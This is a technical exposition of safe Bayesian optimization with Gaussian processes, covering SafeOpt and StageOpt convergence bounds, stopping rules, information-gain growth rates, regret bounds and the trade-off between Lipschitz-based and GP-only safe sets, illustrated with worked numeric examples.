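Under the coverage event, the safe set always stays inside the 0-reachable set $\bar R_0(S_0)$. A correct lower bound is never higher than the true value, so SafeOpt only certifies inputs that someone with exact knowledge of $f$ could also certify. The safe set starts with at least one input and gains at least one each time it grows, so it can grow at most $|\bar R_0(S_0)|-1$ times.

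Multiplying the number of stages by their length gives the theorem's condition, $t^*\ge(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1)\,T$. This bound allows for a last stage in which the safe set does not grow, and is slightly larger than necessary.

The unknown $t^*$ appears on both sides of this inequality, because the multiplier and the information gain both grow with the number of rounds. A solution exists only if $b_t^2\gamma_t$ grows more slowly than $t$. On a finite set of inputs, as Sui and colleagues note, $\gamma_t$ grows at most logarithmically in $t$. A finite $t^*$ therefore always exists for any of the multipliers built from $\gamma_t$, although it may be enormous.

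This can fail with other multipliers. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* builds its bars from a bound on the size of each noise term, which it estimates by simulating the noise. Its optimality theorem has the same form, but $t^*$ may not be finite, as a remark after the theorem acknowledges. According to the remark, the multiplier should grow no faster than $\sqrt t$, and the paper reports such growth in a simulated robot arm. Even that growth does not guarantee a finite $t^*$, because the condition also contains $\gamma_t$, which keeps growing. The underlying problem is that the bars are computed as if every noise term might have its maximum size and push in the worst direction. If the algorithm tests one input repeatedly, the bar at that input shrinks only to about twice the noise bound, whereas bars that allow the noise to average out keep shrinking.

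### Adding instead of multiplying

The count above is much larger than necessary because it counts the full information gain $\gamma_{t^*}$ for every stage. The stages are all part of one run, and the squared widths over all of its first $t$ rounds sum to at most $C_1b_t^2\gamma_t$. SafeOpt therefore tests a point whose confidence interval is wider than $\epsilon$ in fewer than $C_1b_t^2\gamma_t/\epsilon^2$ of those rounds, however many stages there are.

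In every other round all candidate bars are at most $\epsilon$ wide. If the safe set does not yet cover the $\epsilon$-reachable set in such a round, it grows in the next one, which can happen fewer than $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ times. So the optimality guarantee already holds from the first round $t$ with

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{C_1\,b_t^2\,\gamma_t}{\epsilon^2}+|\bar R_0(S_0)| .$$

This bound adds the size of the reachable set, whereas both published theorems multiply by it. Their $t^*$ can therefore be too large by a factor close to the number of reachable inputs. The algorithm is the same under either count.

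### When to stop

A user cannot calculate $t^*$ exactly in advance, because the size of $\bar R_0(S_0)$ depends on the unknown function. Replacing that size with the total number of inputs gives a larger but still valid $t^*$. A better approach is to check the error bars during the run and stop once no candidate's bar is wider than $\epsilon$, as Sui and colleagues propose.

Their rule needs one addition. Each round extends the safe set by only one Lipschitz step, so some inputs may still be eligible to be added when all the error bars are narrow. In one example, the inputs are the integers from 0 to 40, the seed is input 0, the safety threshold is $h=0$, and the Lipschitz constant is a cautious $L=1$. The kernel is squared exponential with lengthscale 40, and the true function is $f(x)=3\,k(x,40)$, which rises from 1.82 at input 0 to 3 at input 40. The noise has standard deviation 0.01,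 and the multiplier is the self-normalised one with $B=3$ and $\delta=1\%$.

After one test at input 0, the error bar there is about 0.15 wide. SafeOpt then certifies input 1 as safe, and the error bar there is only 0.39 wide because the kernel is smooth. Both widths are below $\epsilon=0.5$, so the stopping condition holds and SafeOpt recommends input 0, which has a value of 1.82. But all 41 inputs are reachable at this accuracy, so the benchmark is 3 and the recommendation falls short of the guaranteed value of 2.5.

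The user can fix this without extra tests by repeating the safe-set update with the current bars until no more inputs join, and only then checking the widths. In the example, the next update adds input 2, whose bar is 0.74 wide, so testing continues. Once the safe set has stopped growing and all candidate bars are at most $\epsilon$ wide, the arguments above apply and the recommendation is within $\epsilon$ of the benchmark. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* includes the width condition in its algorithm, but the printed version also lacks a check that the safe set has stopped growing.

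With this addition, the stopping rule certifies the result from the run's data, without an estimate of the reachable set. Checking it every round doesn't increase the failure probability, because the coverage event already spans all rounds. If the widest candidate bar is 0.12, the guarantee holds for $\epsilon=0.12$, and the user can decide whether that is good enough. The certificate is only as reliable as the error bars. If coverage has failed, the rule may be satisfied even though the chosen input is poor or unsafe.

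The rule often takes effect long before $t^*$, for reasons the worst-case count leaves out. Many inputs can join the safe set at once, the tests usually yield less information than the maximum $\gamma_t$, and most inputs drop out of the candidates before their bars are narrow. In the example with eight inputs, expansion ends at input 0.5, where the value is 0.20. Input 0.5 would need an upper bound of at least 0.50 to count as an expander, so it stops being one as soon as its bar is narrower than 0.30. SafeOpt never has to estimate its value to within 0.05 unless the input is still a potential maximiser.

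When no expanders remain, the safe set equals the 0-reachable set, since any input the algorithm could add with exact knowledge would have an expander next to it. The benchmark is then $f^*_0$, the best value reachable with exact knowledge, and $\epsilon$ only limits the final gap. If only one potential maximiser remains as well, it is exactly the best reachable input.

### Expanding first and optimising second

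The proof uses narrow bars at the expanders to show that the safe set grows, and narrow bars at the potential maximisers to show that the recommendation is good. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), pursues these goals in separate phases. It first tests only expanders, always choosing the one with the widest bar for any safety function. When all of these bars are narrower than $\epsilon$, it stops expanding and searches the resulting safe set for the best input, each time testing the certified input with the highest upper bound on performance.

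Its first theorem is nearly the same as SafeOpt's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every test is safe, and after $t^*$ rounds the safe set contains the $\epsilon$-reachable set. The condition for $t^*$ has the same form, the same constant and the same factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$. The proof repeats the lemmas above with $G_t$ in place of $G_t\cup M_t$. It doesn't use performance measurements, so with $n$ safety functions the information gain counts $n$ measurements per round instead of $n+1$. This first theorem doesn't guarantee the quality of any recommendation.

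The second theorem covers the search for the best input. StageOpt lets the user set a separate accuracy $\zeta$ for performance, and the number $Y$ of additional rounds must satisfy

$$\frac{Y}{b_Y^2\,\gamma_Y}\ge\frac{32}{\zeta^2},$$

where $b_Y$ and $\gamma_Y$ now belong to the performance function. The size of the reachable set is absent because the safe set no longer has to grow. The proof bounds the average shortfall of the tested inputs below the best certified value. If the average is at most $\zeta$, at least one tested input must be within $\zeta$ of the best.

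That leaves open which one it is. SafeOpt's rule resolves this by recommending the input with the highest lower bound found so far. The proof bounds the average width of the bars at the tested inputs, so at least one bar was no wider than $\zeta$. StageOpt tested that input because its upper bound was the highest, so its upper bound was at least the best certified value and its lower bound was at most $\zeta$ below that value. The recommended input's lower bound is at least as high, so its value is at least $f^*_\epsilon-\zeta$.

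The two algorithms share a benchmark, but StageOpt's guarantee has two accuracies where SafeOpt's has one. Separate accuracies help if safety and performance have different units. For a drone, a user might want to know angular velocity to within 0.02 radians per second and be content with a rough performance score. Each of StageOpt's two theorems can fail with probability up to $\delta$. The user can run each phase with $\delta/2$ so that both hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

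A StageOpt run that is interrupted during expansion may not have found a good input, because StageOpt does not search for one until expansion ends. SafeOpt tests potential maximisers throughout. StageOpt may also use many tests to enlarge the safe set in directions where performance is poor. So may SafeOpt, since it does not stop testing expanders just because they lead away from the optimum.

The StageOpt paper compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25-by-25 grid, with 100 tests per run and safety functions scaled to a tenth of the performance function. StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found a good input sooner. The difference in scale probably contributed to this, because SafeOpt compares the widths of all the bars directly, and the performance bars were usually much wider.

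In these experiments, StageOpt switched phases when the safe set had not grown for 10 rounds, and after 80 rounds at the latest, rather than according to the theorem. A pause of 10 rounds does not show that expansion is complete, since an expander just above the threshold may need many more tests before the algorithm can certify its neighbour.

The paper also reports 564 trials over ten weeks with a tetraplegic patient, in which a preference-based version of StageOpt chose electrode patterns to improve grip. The algorithm tested no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials it clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, but this was an expert judgement, not a certificate like the one the width condition provides.

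The StageOpt theorems combine the 2017 multiplier with posterior formulas that set $\lambda=\sigma^2$, the same mismatch as in SafeOpt-MC. Because the multiplier's noise term is smaller in StageOpt than in SafeOpt-MC, the self-normalised bound supports the multiplier only if $\sigma$ is close to 1 or larger.

The other problem arises with several safety functions. Suppose one certified input can be used to certify a new input $x$ on the first constraint only, and another can be used to certify it on the second only. The certification rule may combine the two, so $x$ can be reachable. But the printed definition of an expander requires a single input to be enough to certify $x$ on every constraint, so neither input counts as an expander, and expansion can end without certifying $x$. The problem doesn't arise in the appendix, which proves growth for only one safety function. SafeOpt-MC avoids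 it by defining an expander so that one constraint is enough.

The expansion argument doesn't depend on what the inputs represent, so others can reuse it. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies StageOpt's expansion theorem to a policy that takes a target return as its input. The cost there must stay *below* a limit, so the signs are reversed. The algorithm moves to a new target only if the upper bound on the cost at a known target, plus $L$ times the distance between the two targets, stays within the limit. It then maximises reward within the expanded set, as StageOpt does.

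## How many tests the theorem asks for

The optimality guarantee takes effect at round $t^*$, the first round that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{b_{t^*}^2\,\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C_1\left(|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1\right)}{\epsilon^2},\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})} .$$

Suppose that 100 inputs are reachable, the user wants an accuracy of $\epsilon=0.1$, and the noise variance is 0.01. Let the information gain be 10 and the multiplier 2, the value Berkenkamp and colleagues used on their drone. Then $C_1$ is 1.73 and $t^*$ is about 700,000. Their experiment took 30 flights. At five seconds per flight, 700,000 flights would take 40 days of flying time.

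### What each factor contributes

As in the convergence proof, one stage lasts at most $C_1b^2\gamma/\epsilon^2$ tests, and the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|+1$ allows for a separate stage for each reachable input.

$t^*$ depends on the squares of both the accuracy and the multiplier. With a multiplier of 6.4, which the self-normalised bound gave for $\gamma=10$, $t^*$ rises to 7.2 million tests. With the multiplier from the 2015 paper's formula, $t^*$ exceeds 20 trillion, even if the information gain stays at 10.

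The constant $C_1$, which converts information into width, depends on the noise. It is 11.5 for a noise variance of 1, 1.73 for 0.01 and 0.58 for one millionth. A sensor that cuts the variance from 0.01 to one millionth therefore lowers $C_1$ by only a factor of three, and part of that reduction is offset because $\gamma_t$ rises as the noise falls.

Additional constraints greatly increase the number of tests the theorem requires. With five unrelated functions, the joint information gain in the example is 50 and the joint multiplier is about 12.7, so $t^*$ is about 140 million.

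Even the figure of 700,000 is optimistic, because an information gain of 10 is too low for so many tests. Testing a single input 700,000 times yields 9.0 nats, which leaves only one nat for additional information about the other 99 inputs. If the values at the 100 inputs are unrelated, $\gamma_t$ is $50\ln(1+t)$, and $t^*$ is 63 million with the same multiplier of 2.

### How a true bound can be so loose

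The theorem says that the recommendation is good from round $t^*$ onwards. It doesn't say that the recommendation is bad before then, so a drone that flies well after 30 trials is no counterexample. (The drone run also used a variant without a Lipschitz constant, which the optimality half does not cover.)

For the drone's own kernel, the theorem guarantees nothing after 30 tests. The search range was 14 lengthscales wide in each gain, so 30 settings can all lie at least 2.8 lengthscales apart. At that distance the kernel is below 0.05, and each test could reveal almost as much as the first. In that case, the formula implies only that the error bars are no wider than they were before the first test.

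The actual function was much easier to learn than the hardest functions the theorem covers. Berkenkamp and colleagues expected this controller's score to be roughly quadratic in the two gains, and a quadratic function of two variables has only six coefficients. The theorem has to hold for every function that satisfies the norm bound, including functions with a separate bump or dip in every part of the range.

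Part of the looseness comes from the proof. The last section showed that the two published theorems multiply where they could add, which brings 700,000 down to about 7,000. Counting the tests at each input separately gives an even lower number. After $n$ tests at an input, its posterior standard deviation is less than $\sigma/\sqrt n$, whatever happens elsewhere. Its error bar is therefore at most $\epsilon$ wide once

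$$n \;\ge\; \frac{4\,b_t^2\,\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} .$$

In the example, that takes 16 tests, so SafeOpt can test points whose bars are wider than $\epsilon$ at most 1,600 times. It needs fewer than 100 further rounds in which the safe set grows.

| Way of counting | Multiplier 2 | Multiplier 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Published theorem | 700,000 | 7.2 million |
| Adding instead of multiplying | 7,000 | 71,000 |
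| Counting each input separately | 1,700 | 16,500 |

All three counts apply to the same algorithm. The separate count is lower here because $C_1$ is set for untested inputs. Once the algorithm has tested an input several times, $C_1$ overstates the square of the remaining width by a factor of up to about 22 at this noise level. The difference is largest when the sensor is very accurate. At a noise variance of one millionth, one test per input is enough and the separate count is 200, while the published formula still gives more than 230,000.

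The separate count ignores what a test reveals about neighbouring inputs, so the counts based on the information gain are better for a smooth function on a fine grid.

### How fast the information gain grows

The more slowly $\gamma_t$ grows, the sooner the condition for $t^*$ holds. The growth rate depends on the kernel and on the number $d$ of parameters that the engineer is tuning:

| Kernel | Growth of $\gamma_t$ |
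|---|---|
| Linear | $d\log t$ |
| Squared exponential | $(\log t)^{d+1}/(\log\log t)^d$ |
| Matérn with smoothness $\nu$ | $t^{\,d/(2\nu+d)}$ |

The rate for linear functions contains a logarithm because such a function has only $d$ unknown slopes, and each further test makes their estimates only a little more precise. Hu and Simchi-Levi give this rate as an upper bound. The other two rates come from *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026), which proves that both are exact up to constant factors.

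The Matérn rate comes from balancing two terms. If $f$ were known at every point of a grid of about $M^d$ points, its values between them would still have a variance of order $M^{-2\nu}$, which is smaller for smoother kernels. The tests can therefore give about $M^d$ units of information about the values on the grid, plus a remainder of order $tM^{-2\nu}/\sigma^2$ from the gaps. The two terms balance when $M^{2\nu+d}=t/\sigma^2$, which makes $M^d$ equal to $(t/\sigma^2)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$. For the lower bound, Janz and colleagues show that tests on a regular lattice yield this much information.

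Earlier upper bounds for the Matérn kernel either had an extra logarithmic factor or relied on an assumption about the kernel's eigenfunctions that, as far as Janz and colleagues know, nobody has verified. The new result removes both problems, but its constants are unspecified, so it doesn't give a user a number to put into the formula for $t^*$. To get one, the user has to approximate $\gamma_t$ numerically, which Berkenkamp and colleagues note is possible to within a small constant factor.

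### When the condition has no solution

The frequentist multiplier contains $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$, so $b_t^2$ grows like $\gamma_t$ and the product $b_t^2\gamma_t$ grows like $\gamma_t^2$. The condition can hold for every $\epsilon$ only if $\gamma_t^2$ grows more slowly than $t$. Linear and squared exponential kernels satisfy this in any dimension. For a Matérn kernel, the exponent $d/(2\nu+d)$ has to be below one half, which means

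$$\nu > d/2 .$$

*Gaussian Process Bandits with Paired Auxiliary Observations* (2026) uses the same condition to keep this exponent below one half. A Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$, like the one for the drone, satisfies the condition for one or two parameters, but not for three or more. So an engineer who adds a third gain to the search can lose the optimality guarantee without noticing, although the safety guarantee is unaffected.

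Where the condition does hold, $t^*$ can still rise very steeply as the accuracy improves. If $\gamma_t$ grows like $t^p$, then $t^*$ grows like $(1/\epsilon^2)^{1/(1-2p)}$. The table shows by how much $t^*$ eventually rises when the user halves $\epsilon$:

| Number of parameters | $\nu=1/2$ | $\nu=3/2$ | $\nu=5/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite bound | 16 times | 8 times |
| 2 | no finite bound | 1,024 times | 25 times |
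| 3 | no finite bound | no finite bound | 256 times |
| 4 | no finite bound | no finite bound | 262,144 times |
| 5 | no finite bound | no finite bound | no finite bound |

With a squared exponential kernel, the factor is only slightly above 4 once $\epsilon$ is small. But a better bound is not a good enough reason to choose that kernel, because a kernel that is too smooth for the function can invalidate the safety guarantee as well.

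These growth rates describe a continuous domain, whereas the SafeOpt theorem assumes a finite set $D$. On a finite set the tests eventually run out of new inputs, and

$$\gamma_t \;\le\; \frac{|D|}{2}\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{t}{|D|\,\sigma^2}\Big),$$

with equality if the values at different inputs are unrelated and the algorithm tests them all equally often. This is the logarithmic growth that keeps $t^*$ finite on a finite set, even for a Matérn-3/2 kernel with three parameters.

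The published $t^*$ depends strongly on the number of inputs, $|D|$. When the values are unrelated, $\gamma_t$ is roughly proportional to $|D|$. If all inputs are also reachable, $t^*$ grows like the square of $|D|$ with a constant multiplier, and like its cube with a multiplier that contains $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$. For 100 unrelated inputs, a norm bound of 1 and $\delta=1\%$, the self-normalised multiplier gives a $t^*$ of about 56 billion. Adding instead of multiplying removes one power of $|D|$ in each case.

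### Finer grids

Dividing each of two gains into 100 steps instead of 10 raises the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000. If all of them are reachable and the information gain stays at 10, the published $t^*$ rises from 700,000 to about 70 million, even though the drone is the same and the problem is no harder.

The increase comes from the assumption that each new input may need its own stage. On a fine grid, neighbouring inputs have almost the same value, so a test that narrows the error bar at one input also narrows those nearby. The information gain reflects this, since it can never exceed its value on the continuous domain, but the factor $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ can grow without limit as the grid gets finer.

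Adding instead of multiplying leaves one term that depends on the grid, for the rounds in which all bars are narrow but the safe set is still growing step by step. The user can remove that term by repeating the safe-set update within each round until no more inputs join, the same change that the stopping rule needed. A round in which every candidate's bar is at most $\epsilon$ wide then always has a safe set that covers the $\epsilon$-reachable set, and the optimality guarantee holds from the first round with

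$$t \;\ge\; \frac{C_1\,b_t^2\,\gamma_t}{\epsilon^2} .$$

In the example this is about 6,900 tests, on the coarse grid and on the fine one.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, proved a bound of the same form, with the same constant, directly for a continuous domain. Their subject is a robot that explores unknown terrain and can only measure the safety function where it can safely drive. The first theorem in the paper leaves the robot's movement aside. The algorithm may test any point whose lower error bar clears the threshold and whose bar is at least $\epsilon$ wide, and it stops when no such point remains. If $n^*$ is the largest integer with

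$$\frac{n^*}{b_{n^*}^2\,\gamma_{n^*}} \;\le\; \frac{C_1}{\epsilon^2},$$

then with high probability every test is safe and the algorithm stops after at most $n^*$ of them. The algorithm doesn't have to choose the widest bar, which helps a robot that would otherwise have to cross the whole terrain for each measurement.

The theorem assumes a continuous kernel scaled to 1, a known bound on the norm of the safety function, sub-Gaussian noise, and a product $b_n^2\gamma_n$ that grows more slowly than $n$. Prajapat and colleagues describe this last assumption as unrestrictive for common kernels whose eigenvalues decay fast enough. For Matérn kernels, fast enough again means $\nu>d/2$, and on a continuous domain there is no finite set to rescue the bound. (The multiplier has the same form as in SafeOpt-MC and the same mismatch with the posterior formulas, so it is too small for systems with little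 noise.)

The conclusion is also narrower than SafeOpt's. After $n^*$ tests, the algorithm's estimate of the safety function is accurate to within $\epsilon$ everywhere in the set it has certified, but the theorem doesn't establish how large that set is. Establishing its size requires further assumptions in the paper, including a safe initial set and regular reachable sets.

### The last recommendation and the tests along the way

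SafeOpt's optimality guarantee concerns the input the algorithm recommends. It doesn't limit how poorly the tested inputs perform, as long as they are safe. This suits an engineer who tunes a drone once and then flies it for years, but it suits a patient less well because the patient receives every stimulation pattern the algorithm tests.

The usual measure for the second situation is cumulative regret, the total shortfall of all tests against the best input $x^*$:

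$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(x^*)-f(x_t)\big].$$

If $R_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average value of the tested inputs approaches the best value. A bound on $R_T$ also guarantees how good a recommendation the tests can provide, since at least one tested input must have a value within $R_T/T$ of the best. However, a good final recommendation does not limit the regret accumulated during testing.

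Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved a regret bound for an algorithm called SGP-UCB, which has a separate safety function $g$. For the first $T'$ rounds it tests seeds at random. After that it always tests the input with the highest upper bound on $f$ among those whose lower bound on $g$ clears the threshold. With probability at least $1-3\delta$, and for large enough $T$,

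$$R_T \;\le\; A\,T' + \sqrt{C_1\,T\,b_T^2\,\gamma_T},$$

where $A$ bounds how much $f$ varies between inputs. The first term covers the random phase, in which the tests may be as bad as a safe test can be.

The benchmark is stricter than SafeOpt's because it is the best input anywhere in $D$ with $g(x)\ge h+\epsilon$, even if unsafe inputs separate it from every seed. The algorithm also needs no Lipschitz constant.

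In return, SGP-UCB needs seeds varied enough for measurements at them to determine $g$ everywhere else, while SafeOpt can start from a single seed. If $g$ is linear in two parameters, two seeds in different directions are enough, because the two slopes fix the whole function. A squared exponential kernel can require on the order of $(d+\log(T/\epsilon))^d$ seeds.

The length of the random phase depends heavily on how different the seeds are. For a linear $g$ with two seeds of length 1, 100 inputs, 100,000 rounds, $\delta=1\%$, and the same accuracy and noise as before, the theorem requires a random phase of about 1,070 rounds if the seeds are at right angles. If the angle between them is 10 degrees, it requires about 70,000. An engineer's safe settings often resemble each other, so the second case may be more realistic.

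Amani and colleagues also assume that $f$ and $g$ are random draws from Gaussian processes, so their guarantee is Bayesian. Its multiplier grows only with the logarithms of $|D|$ and $t$, so the regret bound requires only that $\gamma_T$, rather than $\gamma_T^2$, grow more slowly than $T$. Every Matérn kernel meets this condition.

In simulations by Amani and colleagues, with 100 inputs and 500 rounds, their algorithm SGP-UCB had lower average regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when it started with many seeds, but did poorly when it started with few. The comparison put SafeOpt-MC at a disadvantage, because they let it stop exploring and test its best input only from round $t^*$, which the formula puts above 100,000 for their accuracy of 0.01. For SGP-UCB, they didn't use the theoretical length of the random phase, and stopped that phase after 100 rounds at the latest. They write that all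 existing guarantees for safe optimisation with Gaussian processes have constants too loose for a useful comparison.

### How few tests could be enough

An upper bound of 700,000 would be easier to judge next to a lower bound, a number of tests that no safe algorithm can do without. A simple one follows from the Lipschitz rule. Imagine a chain of inputs where the value at each one exceeds what is needed to certify the next by exactly $\epsilon$. If one of these values were slightly more than $\epsilon$ lower, the next input could be unsafe. A learner that knows $L$ but nothing else about the shape of $f$ must therefore tell the two cases apart before it takes the step. With normal noise and an error probability of $\delta$ either way, this takes on average at least

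$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}$$

tests at that input. For $\epsilon=0.1$, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\delta=1\%$, that is 7.5 tests per step, or about 740 for a chain of 100 inputs. Counting each input separately gave an upper bound of 1,700 or 16,500, depending on the multiplier. So for a chain like this the separate count is reasonably close to the truth, while the published theorem is too high by a factor of about a thousand or more.

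That argument doesn't apply to a learner that also uses the kernel, since a smooth kernel may rule out the sudden drop. For a more structured problem, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, have a lower bound and an algorithm that nearly matches it. A scientist wants to find the most effective of several drugs. The effect of drug $i$ at dose $a$ is $a\theta_i$, its side effects are $a\mu_i$, and the side effects must stay below a limit in every trial. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the best drug and drug $i$, each at its highest safe dose. Let $r_i=\theta_i/\mu_i$ be the effect of drug $i$ per unit of side effects, and $r_{\text{best}}$ the same ratio for the best drug. With noise of variance 1 and no upper limit on the dose itself, the expected number of trials is at least

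$$\frac23\,\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}\;\sum_{i\,\ne\,\text{best}}\frac{1+r_{\text{best}}^2+r_i^2}{\Delta_i^2} .$$

The sum runs over all drugs except the best one. The 1 in the numerator accounts for the trials needed to compare the drugs' effects, which would be needed even without a safety limit. The other two terms account for the trials needed to find out how high the safe doses go. For two drugs with $\mu=1$, effects of 1.0 and 0.9 per unit of dose, a limit of 1 and $\delta=1\%$, the bound is about 700 trials, of which 250 are for the comparison and 450 for locating the safe doses.

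The bound holds even if someone tells the scientist which doses are allowed. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues nearly matches it without that help, so being careful during the search adds little to the leading term in the number of tests for this problem. Most of the tests are needed to find where the limit is. This probably doesn't carry over to SafeOpt, because a linear response has no narrow passages between good regions, while in SafeOpt's setting such a passage can make caution require many more tests.

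*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) studies a related problem in which tests may violate the constraint and only the final choice has to be safe, up to a tolerance. Its test count is therefore not a guide to how many tests SafeOpt needs. Its algorithm saves tests by putting little effort into checking whether an option is safe once it has found a better option that is safe. SafeOpt has no such rule for its expanders, because it might have to go through a poor region to reach a better one.

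### Newer analyses of the unconstrained algorithm

The central inequality in SafeOpt's proof comes from the analysis of GP-UCB, the unconstrained algorithm that always tests the input with the highest upper bound. The standard regret bound for GP-UCB is of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$, so it has the same difficulty with rough Matérn kernels. *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (Whitehouse, Ramdas and Wu, 2023) avoids this difficulty by letting the noise variance $\lambda$ in the posterior formulas grow with the planned number of tests $T$, although the real noise stays the same.

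The same step works for SafeOpt's test count. For a general $\lambda$ of at least 1, the number of tests needed is roughly proportional to $\lambda b^2\gamma_T/\epsilon^2$, where the information gain $\gamma_T$ now grows like $(T/\lambda)^{d/(2\nu+d)}$. A larger $\lambda$ increases this count directly but also lowers the multiplier $b$ and the information gain. If $\lambda$ grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+2d)}$, the product $\lambda b^2\gamma_T$ grows like $T^{d/(\nu+d)}$. This is slower than $T$ for every Matérn kernel and any number of parameters, so the condition $\nu>d/2$ is no longer needed. For the drone's kernel with two gains, halving $\epsilon$ then multiplies the number of tests by about 25 instead of 1,024. Safety is unaffected because the self-normalised error bars are valid for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance.

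Hu and Simchi-Levi list further methods that come close to the best possible rates, such as collecting data in batches or choosing tests without looking at the measured values. SafeOpt partly resembles the second kind, because the width of a newly computed error bar depends on where the tests were and not on what they returned. But the measured values decide which inputs are safe and which are candidates, so the narrower error bars for tests chosen in advance don't apply to a SafeOpt run as it stands.

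Raising $\lambda$ helps little in an experiment with 30 flights. With $\lambda=0.01$, testing an input once reduces the posterior standard deviation there from 1 to 0.10, but with $\lambda=10$ it falls only to 0.95. A large $\lambda$ allows a smaller multiplier, but the first error bars may still be too wide to certify any input beyond the seeds.

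## What is lost when the safe set no longer uses a Lipschitz constant

Berkenkamp and colleagues did not use the theorem's safe set in their drone flights. They dropped the Lipschitz constant $L$ because a suitable value is hard to find. They also found it redundant, since the kernel already encodes how smooth the function should be, and they consider a kernel easier to specify than a Lipschitz constant on its own. With the kernel they used, the function's likely rate of change depends on the ratio of the prior standard deviation to the lengthscale, so a user who also sets $L$ is specifying much the same property twice, possibly inconsistently.

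Their replacement certifies an input if its own error bar clears the threshold:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{\,x\in D : \mu_{t-1}(x)-b_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\ge h\,\} .$$

With several constraints, the error bar of every constraint has to clear its threshold at $x$. This is the GP-only safe set.

The safety guarantee survives, and its proof gets shorter. Seeds are safe by assumption. For any other input in $S_t$, coverage gives

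$$f(x)\;\ge\;\mu_{t-1}(x)-b_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)\;\ge\; h .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every test in the run is safe, provided that $b_t$ is a valid multiplier. The user no longer has to supply a valid Lipschitz constant $L$.

### Where the convergence proof breaks

The optimality guarantee does not carry over in the same way, because two steps of the earlier argument fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that for the GP-only set it is "difficult to prove the full exploration" of the reachable set, and they leave it unproved.

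One loss is the guarantee that the safe set never shrinks. The practical version of SafeOpt no longer intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so an input once certified as safe can later lose that status. A run then no longer divides into a limited number of stages, so the optimality proof, which relies on counting those stages, no longer applies.

Bottero and colleagues repair this easily by keeping every input that has ever been certified as safe. If the coverage event occurs, all the lower bounds computed so far were correct, so inputs certified earlier are still safe. For a single constraint, their rule gives the same safe set as intersecting the confidence intervals.

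The step that forces the safe set to grow is harder to replace. The Lipschitz rule could certify an untested input $x$ from a narrow error bar at a certified neighbour $z$, whereas the GP-only rule uses the error bar at $x$ itself. Tests at $z$ also narrow the error bar at $x$, but not below the uncertainty about $f(x)$ that would remain if $f(z)$ were known exactly. Every candidate can therefore have a narrow error bar without the safe set growing.

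The definition of an expander also contained $L$. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest a test that does not need it. For each certified input, the algorithm adds a hypothetical reading at the upper end of the error bar, recomputes the posterior, and counts how many new inputs would clear the threshold. They warn that this can take a lot of computation. The test can also miss useful inputs if the model treats the hypothetical reading as being as noisy as a real one. Suppose the prior mean is at the threshold, the prior and noise variances are both 1, and the multiplier is 2. A single hypothetical reading of 2 at an untested seed moves the posterior mean there to 1 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.71, so the lower end of the bar is still below the threshold and no new input qualifies. Yet 100 real readings averaging 1.5 at the seed would certify everything within 0.66 lengthscales if the kernel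 is squared exponential. The algorithm does not sample such an input unless it is a potential maximiser.

A compromise is to take the safe set from the Gaussian process and use $L$ only to pick expanders, as Bottero and colleagues did when they ran SafeOpt in their comparisons. A wrong $L$ then cannot cause an unsafe test. On random functions, they recorded a violation rate of 0.001 with both $L=0.01$ and $L=1$, compared with 0.379 for an algorithm that ignored the constraint. But SafeOpt still uses $L$ to choose where to explore, which explains why a poor choice of $L$ delayed it at the narrow passage in their one-dimensional test.

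Without $L$, the optimality proof no longer guarantees how large the certified set becomes. Its last step, which shows that narrow confidence intervals lead to a good recommendation within that set, still holds because it doesn't use $L$.

### How far one reading reaches

A small calculation shows how the two rules differ. Let the threshold be $h=0$, equal to the prior mean, and let the kernel be squared exponential with variance 1 and lengthscale $\ell$. A noise-free test at a seed gives the value $m>0$. At distance $d$ from the seed, where the kernel value is $k=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$, the posterior mean is $mk$ and the posterior standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-k^2}$. The GP-only rule certifies the input if $mk\ge b\sqrt{1-k^2}$, which rearranges to

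$$d\;\le\;\ell\,\sqrt{\ln\!\big(1+m^2/b^2\big)} .$$

For $m=1$ and $b=2$ this is about 0.47 lengthscales.

With this kernel, a norm bound $B$ implies the Lipschitz constant $L=B/\ell$. For $B=2$, the Lipschitz rule gives a radius of $m/L=0.5$ lengthscales. Without noise, $b=B$ is a valid multiplier, so comparing the two rules at that value is fair. Because $\ln(1+r^2)\le r^2$, the GP-only radius from a single noise-free reading is then always shorter than the Lipschitz radius, though here the difference is small.

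The loss becomes large once the multiplier has to allow for noise. Suppose $B=1$, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, $\delta=1\%$, and 100 readings at the seed average 0.5. The self-normalised multiplier is then 5.3. The posterior standard deviation at the seed is only 0.01, so the lower bound there is 0.45, and the Lipschitz rule reaches 0.45 lengthscales. The GP-only rule applies the same multiplier at untested inputs, where the standard deviation is much larger, so it reaches only 0.09 lengthscales.

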